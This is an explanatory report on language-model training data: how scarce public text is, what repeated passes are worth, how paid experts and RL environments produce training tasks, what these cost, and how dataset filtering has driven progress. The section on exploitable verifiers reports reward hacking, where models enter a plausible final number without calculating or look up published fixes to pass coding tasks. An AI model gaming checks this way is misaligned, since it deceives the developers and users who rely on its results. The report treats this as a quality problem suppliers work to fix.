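Some kinds of text are already scarce. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, note that about 100 million tokens is a realistic limit for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian after filtering one common web collection. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, write that the available text in mathematics and code is often orders of magnitude less than a compute budget could use.

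### What is a second pass worth?

The third row of the table counts each repeated token as equal to a new one. Muennighoff and colleagues tested how accurate this is by training more than 400 models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters. In one comparison with compute held fixed, a model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss just 0.5% higher than an otherwise identical model trained once on 178 billion tokens.

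They summarised the runs in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would do as much good:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a fitted constant of about 15. On this estimate, four passes are worth as much as one pass over 3.7U distinct tokens, 16 passes are worth as much as 10.5U, and no number of passes is worth more than 16U. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) describes the 2023 result as showing that repeated text is nearly as good as fresh text for up to about four passes, that repetition brings useful gains up to about 16, and that it brings none after 40.

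In the formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful. Its makers acknowledged this fault, and some of their own models got worse when trained for too long. Lovelace and colleagues added a penalty, which in its simplest form is a constant times R × N/U, where N is the number of parameters. Repetition therefore does more harm to a large model trained on little text. To test this, they used three formulas to decide how to allocate the same compute on 500 million distinct tokens, then trained the resulting models.

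| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, which treats repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is effectively choosing between. The best result came from a much larger model and only three passes. Strong weight decay, which Kim and colleagues had also used, cut the penalty by about 70%.

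*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026), the most careful measurement so far, compared training on repeated text with training the same model on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to 0.5 after four or five passes with about 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes with 300. Repeating one chunk several times in a row before moving to the next made the model much worse.

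Chai and Xiong also found that larger models tolerate fewer passes over a fixed text. The best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger, but the extra loss from repetition depends on the number of extra passes divided by the distinct tokens per parameter. When Chai and Xiong trained a billion-parameter model with one distinct token per parameter, repeated tokens were worth 0.59 as much as fresh ones over four passes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, so with 100 trillion distinct tokens it would have about 60 per parameter. Four passes should therefore be fairly safe, although nobody has published a test near that scale.

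For four passes on a billion tokens, Chai and Xiong measured repeated tokens as worth between 0.59 and 0.81 as much as new ones. At those values, four passes on 100 trillion distinct tokens would be worth 280 to 340 trillion new tokens. The 2023 formula gives about 370 trillion. Epoch's 300 trillion is therefore a fair estimate of what four passes would deliver, and the 400 trillion in the table is somewhat high.

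Repetition also helps developers get more out of smaller, more expensive collections. Kim and colleagues made several passes over 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical text, averaged several models, and did better than the usual recipe did with the whole collection. In post-training, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that repeating a small set of long worked solutions can work better than spending the same number of training steps on new ones. If that holds for expert demonstrations in general, a laboratory needs to buy fewer of them.

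### What could enlarge or shrink the stock

Code is the easiest addition to the supply of ordinary text. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a model's ordinary training text with Python programs and saw no drop on language tasks. AI labs have long trained on code, so it is no longer an untapped source.

The largest untouched store of human text is private. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, and that using all of it would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. They doubt that laboratories will do so, because training on private messages would be a grave breach of privacy, the text is probably of lower quality than the web, and it is split among competing companies.

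Books are a much smaller source. DePue cites Anthropic's book-scanning project as an example of a laboratory building its own dataset. At 100,000 words a book, a million books come to about 0.13 trillion tokens, under half a percent of DeepSeek's corpus. Scanning books makes sense for the quality of the writing and for material that never reached the web, but it adds little to the total. The same is probably true of most licensed archives. DePue expects licensing to make models less alike, since they have all learned so far from much the same internet.

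Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the world's images hold the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens and its video 1,350 trillion, counting 30 tokens for each image or second of video. Adding these to the raw text of the indexed web would roughly quadruple the stock and extend the supply by another 1.6 years at the faster growth rate. This assumes that a token of video is as useful for training as a token of text, and there is little evidence for that.

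Website owners blocked AI companies from a quarter of high-quality sources between 2023 and 2024, according to a Data Provenance Initiative finding reported in Benzinga's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever Rings Alarm Bells*. Losing a quarter of the whole stock would make text run out only about four months sooner at the faster growth rate. But these are the better sources, and a copy made before the block does not include anything the site has published since. The restrictions probably harm a model's knowledge of recent events more than they harm the total supply of text.

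### Is data like fossil fuel?

At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever called data the fossil fuel of AI and said, "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more" (news report reposted by Low, 2024). He thought that existing data could still take AI further, but that the limit would eventually force laboratories to train models differently.

The comparison with oil is apt in that the internet built up over decades for other reasons and AI companies got it almost free. But data, unlike oil, can be copied, as The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"* points out. The gain from adding text that a model has not yet seen is what runs out.

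Kan and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that Sutskever was wrong to treat the amount of good data as finite. They write that "if demand is strong enough, market forces will find a way". They cite the new industry that makes RL tasks, in which Mercor, Surge and Handshake each take in more than $1 billion a year.

This reply does not work for pretraining text, because hired writers, like Scale's experts, are too slow. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that even 10 million full-time typists would produce only about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. That would roughly match the existing stock of distinct text, and most of it would be poor. A market can supply useful amounts of RL tasks, however, because each task provides a lot of training. Sutskever was right about the text that models learned from in 2024, and Kan and colleagues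 are right that laboratories could buy other training data.

### Did the wall stop progress?

In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall the scaling of AI. Scaling has not stalled. Going by published figures, laboratories had not used up the good public text by late 2026, and they could still train on it several more times.

A slowdown in pretraining is more plausible. Published training sets grew about 1.5-fold a year from 2024 to 2026, down from an earlier rate of 2.4-fold. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites Common Crawl statistics showing that the web grows roughly linearly, which makes it harder to keep doubling the amount of training text. Limited compute could also explain the slowdown. The largest published sets now come from Chinese laboratories, which Kan and colleagues describe as having too little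 compute to reach the frontier, and a laboratory with less compute needs less text.

The change in laboratories' training data is easier to see. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open models, lists about 21.6 terabytes of pretraining data, of which only 5.3 terabytes is web and question-answering text. The rest is mathematical solutions, code reasoning, planning, games and rewritten text. The A.X K2 team substantially increased the share of software engineering and tool use in its pretraining data, and DeepSeek added examples of agent work in the middle of training.

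This is best described as a move towards post-training, and towards pretraining data that resembles post-training data. DePue says that RL also began with a free supply, the gradable mathematics and coding problems already online, but that laboratories are now quickly running out of hard ones. New problems have to be made, increasingly by experts.

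## How is frontier data made, and what do laboratories pay for it?

A new training task starts with something a model gets wrong. Suppose a laboratory asks its model for a spreadsheet showing whether an investor should buy a company with borrowed money. The loan is $100 million at 8% interest, and the company will repay $20 million at the end of each year. The spreadsheet looks professional, but it calculates interest on the full $100 million every year, for a total of $40 million over five years. The correct total is $24 million, because the debt shrinks with each repayment. This mistake could lead the investor to reject a good deal, so the laboratory orders tasks that will train the model to avoid it.

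### From failure to training

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build RL environments, for an Epoch AI newsletter published in early 2026. Their interviews show how a supplier would fill such an order.

Someone who does this work for a living, in this case a private-equity analyst, writes the task. She gathers the company's accounts and the loan agreement, asks for the spreadsheet as she would ask a colleague, and builds a correct version herself. One founder told Barber and Denain that knowing the field and knowing how to prompt a model matter more at this stage than knowing machine learning. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a Mercor project in which several hundred contractors wrote questions that users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a long list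 of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

Engineers build the environment. For the investor's spreadsheet, they make a working copy of a program like Excel, load it with the analyst's files, and add tools that let the model open a sheet, edit a cell and recalculate. The same copy can serve hundreds of tasks. Coding environments more often hold a single task, because setting up another software project costs little.

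The analyst and the engineers then write the verifier. A program can check that the balance sheet balances and that the interest matches the analyst's figures. It can't easily check whether the workbook is clear or the summary is sensible, so a language model grades those points against a rubric. The weights in the rubric matter as much as the criteria. In the example below, an analyst and a reviewer agree on what a good spreadsheet contains but not on how much each part should count.

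| Criterion | Analyst's weight | Reviewer's weight | Correct but untidy spreadsheet | Tidy but wrong spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance sheet balances every year | 25 | 20 | met | met |
| Interest falls as the loan shrinks | 30 | 15 | met | missed |
| Investor's return matches the analyst's figure | 20 | 10 | met | missed |
| Assumptions sit apart from the formulas | 15 | 30 | missed | met |
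| Summary explains the main risk | 10 | 25 | missed | met |
| **Score with the analyst's weights** | | | 75 | 50 |
| **Score with the reviewer's weights** | | | 45 | 75 |

With the reviewer's weights, RL would train the model towards the mistake that the laboratory wanted to remove. The reviewer's position still has some merit, because a colleague can correct one formula in a tidy workbook in minutes, whereas nobody trusts a tangled workbook. As 凤凰网 points out, no objective test shows whether a financial analysis is good, and AI companies have spent billions of dollars getting professionals to write standards that can be used instead.

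Next, the laboratory runs its current model on the task dozens of times to see how often it succeeds. If it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, the analyst changes the task and the laboratory tests it again. An auditor also reads the high-scoring attempts to check whether they deserved their scores. The task goes into training only after these checks.

Laboratories can also keep a finished task back as a test, or collect the model's successful attempts at it and train on those as demonstrations. One start-up employee estimated that demand for training tasks is 10 to 20 times demand for test tasks. A founder said that laboratories behind the frontier often prefer demonstrations because large-scale RL is hard to run.

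### Why the difficulty has to be right

Common RL methods train a model by comparing its attempts at the same task. If some attempts pass and others fail, training can favour whatever the successful ones did. If all pass or all fail, there is nothing to compare, and the compute used on them is wasted.

Let p be the probability that the model passes on any one attempt. Eight independent attempts all pass with probability p^8 and all fail with probability (1 − p)^8. The chance of a mixed result is therefore

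1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

| Pass rate of one attempt | Mixed result in 8 attempts | Mixed result in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 3% | 22% | 86% |
| 10% | 57% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 70% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% |

At a pass rate of 1%, a laboratory that runs attempts in groups of eight needs about 13 groups to get one the model can learn from. At 50%, nearly every group is useful. Larger groups help with hard tasks but cost more. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

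A task that the model never passes may be too hard for now, or it may be impossible because a file is missing or the verifier is broken. Some suppliers check by having another expert attempt the task without seeing the answer. If the expert succeeds, the task may still be worth keeping, since a model that improves on easier tasks can start to pass it. One interviewee suggested a mixture of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%.

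Once the pass rate reaches about 70%, the laboratory might drop the task, probably because the model has little left to learn from it and the compute would be better used on a harder one. The formula doesn't explain this, because 94% of groups would still be mixed. Tasks therefore become less useful as models improve, unlike encyclopedia articles, which remain useful for pretraining the next model. A spreadsheet task that was hard enough in spring may be useless for training the autumn model, and the laboratory then has to buy another.

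The formula strictly applies only to pass-or-fail grading. With a weighted rubric, eight spreadsheets that all fall short can still get eight different scores, so partial credit makes hard tasks easier to learn from. It also makes the model more sensitive to the choice of weights.

### Contrived tasks and real recordings

Frontier models now handle most ordinary requests well, so experts spend much of their time making tasks harder. Kan and colleagues argue that this tends to make the tasks unrealistic. An analyst inventing a difficult spreadsheet problem may add conditions that no client would impose. Their example is a task from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, that asks for a travel itinerary in a prompt of more than 1,000 words. The prompt supplies all the details, when in real life the hard part would be finding them in emails, text messages and websites. Writing the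 prompt would take a person longer than making the itinerary.

A recording of someone's screen at work avoids this problem, because somebody needed the task done. It shows where the analyst looked for the loan terms and what she checked before sending the file. It also captures the finished spreadsheet, which a programmer needs to write an automatic check. New recordings also keep tasks up to date. Kan and colleagues note that a good coding task in July 2026 would have the model direct several helper agents, a way of working that did not exist seven months earlier.

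Data companies are therefore trying to persuade investment banks, law firms and advertising agencies to let them record staff, while Meta records its own staff. Some AI researchers have also recorded themselves at work, according to The Information's *Researchers Record Their Work So AI Can Do Their Jobs*, hoping that a future model can learn the job from their meetings and their decisions at the computer.

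However, a recording shows only what one person did. In The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in July 2026 to sell such data, points out that even when an expert's approach is clearly good, it is hard to know whether the alternatives would have been better or worse. RL has to score those alternatives because the model will try them. Kan and colleagues argue that thousands of recordings of people doing much the same job eventually cover nearly everything that can be done in it. That is plausible for expense reports, but much less so for a merger that happens once.

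### Verifiers that models can exploit

Barber and Denain's interviewees said their main worry about quality was reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task. If the verifier for the investor's spreadsheet checks only the cell with the final return, the model can enter a plausible number and skip the calculation. In coding tasks, models have searched for a published solution or looked at later versions of the software project, which already contain the fix.

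A faulty verifier does more damage than an ordinary mistake in labelled data. One wrong answer among thousands of demonstrations has little effect, but RL reinforces whatever scores well, so the model can end up exploiting a single loophole in every attempt at a task. Closing loopholes takes many rounds of running the model, reading what it did and rewriting the checks. Barber and Denain report that models became less likely to cheat over the year before their interviews, but buyers still ranked this as their biggest problem.

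Some environments are buggy copies of real websites. One researcher complained that "everyone" uses AI to throw these together and that they are useless for training. A model trained on one may learn to work around faults that the real site doesn't have.

Laboratories also worry that experts will have a chatbot do the work, because they would then be paying a specialist's hourly rate for something a model could already produce. Mercor has contractors install monitoring software on their computers. AI assistance does harm when nobody competent checks the model's draft, but it can help when someone does. According to Kan and colleagues, rubrics that a model drafts from recordings and a person then corrects are typically better than those that experts write from scratch.

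Suppliers find checking the work hardest to expand. A founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was fairly easy but "managing them and doing quality control is hard". Another said that only the difficulty of making more tasks at the required standard held back the company's revenue. Wang's 2024 estimate that managing experts was most of the difficulty still seems right.

### What the work pays

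Kan and colleagues report that Mercor's average pay had passed $100 an hour by mid-2026. Sacra, an investment research firm, cites an earlier figure of more than $85. Rates vary widely. 凤凰网 follows a writer it calls Katya, who had lost her marketing work to AI and answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour and up. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour and more, and EconoTimes reported in 2026 that listings offered civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour. These are advertised maximums, not typical earnings, although Kan and colleagues say that the best-paid contractors make more than a million dollars a year.

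Most people do this work as a side job. Mercor's 2.5 million hours for the second quarter of 2026 average about six and a half hours a week for each of the roughly 30,000 people active in a typical week. Bianet describes the workforce as a mix of professionals facing layoffs, writers without enough work, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

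The work is also insecure. Katya's project stopped two days after she joined, and a few days later a manager announced it was cancelled. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, and the induction call was 45 minutes after she signed. Nobody told her whose model she was training. These conditions probably hurt the data as well as the workers, since someone who stays for two days has no time to learn where a model fails.

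At $100 an hour, Mercor's second-quarter hours cost about $250 million. Other figures suggest this is about right. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts the company's gross revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. Contractors receive about two thirds of revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report. That is roughly $410 million over six months, with more than half of it in the second quarter because the company was growing. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported that by August payments were more than $4 million a day, double Sacra's earlier figure.

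About 91% of Mercor's revenue in that half-year came from companies that make foundation models, and its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Mercor can lose such a customer quickly. Meta suspended its work with Mercor in March over a security breach and had not resumed it by July, according to 茄子. Mercor still raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion, as its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*.

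### What a task costs

Laboratories pay for training environments and tasks as well as experts' time. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train an agent, and counts more than 35 companies that sell environments.

| Item | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| High-quality copy of a product like Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
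| Typical task, early 2026 | $200 to $2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Decent coding task, July 2026 | $5,000 or more | Kan and colleagues |
| Unusually complex software task | up to $20,000, rarely | Barber and Denain |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price | Barber and Denain |

Even an expensive environment can be cheap per task. A $300,000 copy that supports 300 tasks adds $1,000 to each.

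Much of the price of coding tasks comes from labour. Mechanize, a start-up that makes them, pays its software engineers more than $400,000 a year and expects one good task a week from each. That is about $8,000 in salary per task, so selling a task once for $5,000 would lose money. The company would have to sell it to several laboratories or charge one of them for exclusive rights.

Mechanize's founders predicted high prices a year earlier. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argued that a laboratory should not economise on tasks when it will spend so much compute on each. They expected an attempt at a typical task to take about 500,000 tokens within a year. At $15 per million tokens, the retail price of Grok 4's output, and with 64 attempts, one training run would cost

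500,000 × 64 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480

If the laboratory reuses the task in five runs, the compute comes to $2,400. Saving a few hundred dollars on a task would make little sense if a poor task wasted $2,400 of compute. They forecast that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models.

Erdil and colleagues clearly stood to gain from that conclusion. Their compute figure is probably too high, because retail prices include a margin and many training tasks are shorter. Still, good coding tasks did reach the price they predicted. The figures in the table do not prove that prices rose across the market between early 2026 and July, because a decent coding task is harder to make than an average task.

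Bad calibration makes usable comparisons more expensive. At these prices, eight attempts cost $60. A laboratory spends about that much per usable comparison on a task with a 50% pass rate, and about $780 on a task with a 1% pass rate.

### Data spending beside the compute bill

All data vendors together take in roughly $7 billion a year, according to DePue. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. One laboratory therefore spends more on compute and infrastructure in three months than all buyers pay data vendors in a year.

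The comparison exaggerates the gap. Anthropic's bill covers running its models for customers, not just training them. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's projected compute spending for 2025 at $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for running models. If the proportions were the same in 2026, research and training would account for about $24 billion of the $40 billion annual bill implied by the third quarter. DePue's $7 billion also leaves out the data that laboratories make themselves, and Barber and Denain found that laboratories were bringing much more of this work in-house.

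Even so, data gets a small share of the money. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments in the year from September 2025, which would be about 4% of that $24 billion. They also cite a projection that OpenAI will spend $19 billion on research compute in 2026.

For a single task, data takes a larger share of spending than compute, the reverse of the total budget. A laboratory that pays $5,000 for a coding task and spends $2,400 on compute for it has put two thirds of the money into data. Compute takes the larger share of the total budget because most of it goes on other things, including pretraining, experiments and serving customers. Data's share of the total budget is therefore a poor guide to how laboratories weigh data against compute where they use them together.

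A low price doesn't show that an input contributes little. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) makes this point about pretraining text, for which laboratories have mostly paid nothing. It estimates what it would cost to have people write the training text of 64 language models from scratch, assuming that they write 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries. Even at that speed and wage, the text would generally have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training run, and about 300 times as much for GPT-4. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would cost about $53 billion.

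Kandpal and Raffel conclude that AI companies underpay the people whose writing they use. Their estimate of the labour is deliberately low, putting the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560 when one edition cost $32 million to produce. But the cost of writing a text again overstates what a buyer would pay for it, because a laboratory charged that much would train on far less text or repeat what it had. The argument also concerns writers who received nothing, not specialists who agreed to $100 an hour. This report uses it only to support the narrower point that public text was essential to every one of these models and barely appeared in their budgets.

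### Is data cheap, or impossible to buy faster?

Laboratories may spend a small share of their budgets on data because they already buy all they can use and would gain little from more. In that case, data is not the bottleneck. But good data may also be so scarce that laboratories would gladly spend more but can't get it quickly at any reasonable price. Data could then be the bottleneck, even at 4% of the budget.

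Anthropic, at least, has ample money to buy data. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in compute commitments. Its cash is nearly 19 times the data vendors' combined annual sales.

Prices and delays could show whether good data is cheap or scarce, provided that the tasks compared are similar. Suppose a laboratory doubles its order for spreadsheet tasks, keeping the difficulty and the audit standard fixed. If the tasks arrive on time, at the old price and with no higher rejection rate, good data is cheap. If the price jumps, delivery slips by months or auditors reject a larger fraction, it is scarce. A laboratory could also offer twice the price for faster delivery. If that brings no more usable tasks within the quarter, something other than money is limiting supply. Expert pay alone can't answer the question,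 because it also rises when laboratories start hiring surgeons instead of copywriters.

Neither laboratories nor vendors publish delivery times or reject rates, but indirect evidence suggests that expert hours are plentiful. Between Sacra's earlier figures and the summer of 2026, Mercor's daily payments to contractors doubled while average pay rose by about 18%, so hours must have grown by around 70%. Foody says Mercor's network has more than five million experts, but only about 30,000 work in a given week. Katya's cancelled project also suggests that laboratories sometimes suddenly stop wanting a particular kind of data.

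Difficult, audited tasks seem scarce. Suppliers say quality control is what limits them, and an engineer on $400,000 a year makes one good coding task a week. Environments also take time to build. The start-up Deeptune, which Mercor bought in 2026, spent two years copying hundreds of business applications. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子. This is consistent with organising and checking the work being worth more than the hours worked, although Mercor may also have become more efficient as it grew.

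So the shortage seems to be of the people and systems that turn expertise into sound tasks. This partly supports Wang's idea of a foundry, which was meant to do that work, but gives less support to the claim that expert knowledge itself is running short. The shortage can ease quickly if software takes over more of the checking. Foody says Mercor already spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries.

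### The forecasts of $100 billion

DePue expects laboratories to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. Spending would have to nearly double every year to reach that from $7 billion in 2026. He reasons that data is as important as compute and that budgets will come to reflect this. He also thinks each new dataset becomes more valuable as models improve, because the last 1% of a job can be the difference between a tool that helps a worker and a system that replaces one.

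The argument about automating a whole job is stronger than the argument from equal importance, because two inputs can matter equally and cost very different amounts, as Kandpal and Raffel's example of free web text shows. DePue also recommends data companies as an investment. He expects them to prosper until AI no longer needs human data, and thinks that by then everything else will probably have been upended too. He does not say in the post whether he owns shares in any of them.

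The supply of workers would not rule out his forecast. If contractors still received two thirds of revenue and earned $100 an hour, $100 billion in revenue would pay for about 670 million hours, or full-time work for some 330,000 people. Mercor's network alone is 15 times that size. Checking the work of 330,000 experts would be harder than finding them.

Ho's forecast is much more modest than DePue's, though the two are easily confused. He expects laboratories to spend more than $100 billion on data "in the years ahead", but gives no annual rate. Even at its current rate, spending would reach that total in about 14 years. Ho argues that models generalise poorly and that the skills that matter most to the economy barely appear in existing data. His first product is for bioinformatics, where he says leading models succeed about 30% of the time, a convenient level for RL.

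Ho stands to gain if his forecast about data is right. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he had just announced his company when he made these arguments. He also owns about $700,000 of OpenAI shares that he can't yet sell, and he warned former colleagues that the leading laboratories were overvalued. That warning is more credible because it went against his interest as a shareholder, but it doesn't make his forecast about data more credible, since the forecast favors his company.

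茄子 reports that Mercor expects $2.8 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but also that it expects makers of foundation models to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. It hopes to sell tests and training to ordinary businesses instead. People who know its plans told The Information that it will also seek customers among Chinese model developers (*Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*). Mercor would have less reason to look for new customers if it expected its present ones to multiply their spending by 14, though it may just want to depend less on them.

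Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 benchmarks to the US government's list of 18,797 work tasks. Only 924 tasks have at least five matching test questions, and Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Mercor sells material to fill this gap and calls the results provisional. It also left out tests that models have already mastered and limited the number from any one field, both of which make the gap look bigger. The gap doesn't directly measure how much data is left to collect, because a skill without a public test may still be well represented in training data.

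The map still gives a rough guide to cost, though. If each of the 17,873 uncovered tasks needed 1,000 training tasks at $5,000 apiece, one laboratory would pay about $89 billion. If each needed only 100 at $1,000 apiece, it would pay $1.8 billion, less than Anthropic spends on compute in a month. The number of training tasks needed depends mostly on how much of what a model learns from one kind of work carries over to the next.

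## How much of past progress came from better data?

Wang's argument closely resembles an earlier one about expert systems, the leading commercial AI programs of the 1980s. These programs stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s that recommended antibiotics, had about 600 rules. Engineers got the rules by interviewing specialists, who often could not explain how they reached a judgement, and every new field required its own interviews. Edward Feigenbaum, the computer scientist who did most to promote expert systems, called this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

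He was right that the programs lacked knowledge. But interviews never supplied enough of it, and neither did Cyc, a project that began in 1984 and spent decades writing down common sense by hand. Language models got past the bottleneck by learning from text that people had already written. So better algorithms and more compute can end a real shortage of expert knowledge. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge compares today's data industry to a large-scale return of expert systems, with experts supplying examples instead of rules. Examples are more promising because a network can learn things from them that the expert never put into words.

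ImageNet is the usual example of a dataset that changed the field. A team led by Fei-Fei Li released it in 2009, after paying online workers to sort millions of photographs into categories. In 2012, three researchers in Toronto used two gaming graphics chips to train a neural network, AlexNet, on 1.2 million of these photographs. The correct category was among its top five guesses for about 85% of the test photographs, compared with 74% for the runner-up in that year's ImageNet contest.

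AlexNet and the runner-up trained on the same photographs, so AlexNet's lead came from its network and its chips. But a network of that size would have learned much less from the smaller datasets before ImageNet. The data, network and chips each made the others more valuable, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit.

Algorithms then kept improving on the same photographs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* estimates that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, which would come to more than 600-fold over the same period. Estimates of algorithmic progress can therefore differ more than tenfold, even for one well-studied task.

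### Changing the data and nothing else

Researchers can measure what data contributes by training the same model on different datasets with the same compute. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) turns this design into a competition. Entrants get a pool of raw web text, drawn from a collection of 240 trillion tokens, and choose what to keep. A model is then trained on their selection using a fixed recipe and scored on 53 tests.

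Li and colleagues built their dataset, DCLM-Baseline, by removing spam and duplicates, then keeping the tenth of the remaining pages that a simple classifier scored highest. They had trained the classifier to favour pages that resemble answers to instructions or popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline beat one trained on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a strong rival dataset, so the better selection saved more than half the compute.

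The paper's best-known figure is larger. A model trained mostly on DCLM-Baseline, with 6.6 times less compute than Meta's Llama 3 8B, came close to it on language tests. Meta's training methods differed as well as its data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data.

To make FineWeb-Edu, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024) had a Llama 3 model grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a classifier to imitate the grades, and kept only the pages it scored 3 or higher. This cut 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. In models that differed only in their data, the smaller dataset raised accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, from 46% to 57%.

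Later datasets brought smaller compute savings over these two. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) matched DCLM's filtering method with about a third less compute, partly by deleting bad lines from a page instead of discarding the whole page.

| Better dataset | Compared with | Model size | Compute saved at the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Matrix, the next-best public dataset on MMLU | 1.7 billion parameters | about 8-fold, on MMLU |
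| DCLM-Baseline | FineWeb-Edu | 7 billion | more than 2-fold, on MMLU and two averages |
| FLUX | DCLM's filtering method | 3 billion | 1.5-fold, on an average of several tests |

Part of the FLUX filter looks for pages that resemble training questions from the benchmarks later used to grade the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measured the effect of this kind of targeting. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.8 on average when trained on DCLM-Baseline, 66.5 when trained on pages chosen to resemble the test benchmarks, and 65.0 when trained on pages chosen to resemble other benchmarks. With a second pool of web text, targeting the test benchmarks added 1.6 points and targeting other benchmarks added 0.7. Between half and nine tenths of the improvement therefore came from choosing pages to match the test benchmarks in particular.

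The choice of test can reverse the ranking of two datasets. *SmolLM2* (2025) found FineWeb-Edu ahead of DCLM on MMLU but behind it on tests of common sense. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) reports the opposite result on MMLU for larger models trained on a trillion tokens, with DCLM ahead by 53.4 to 42.9. Differences in how the questions were asked probably explain some of the conflict. On MMLU, where random guessing would score 25%, Penedo and colleagues' small model scored 33.6% after 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, while Li and colleagues' model, four times as large, scored 26.3% after 140 billion tokens of the same data.

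Measuring how well models predict unseen text gives a steadier comparison. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026), DCLM beat FineWeb-Edu in all 77 pairs of nearly matched training runs. But this measure also favours some kinds of data over others. Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu made a model worse at predicting ordinary web pages, though it raised the model's exam scores.

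### Does filtering still help large models?

Filtering matters most when compute is scarce. A lab that can train on only a hundredth of the web should pick the best hundredth. With more compute, it has to choose between repeating good pages and adding worse ones. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that its dataset kept its lead over DCLM as training grew from 200 billion to 1 trillion tokens, but frontier models are trained on far more tokens than that.

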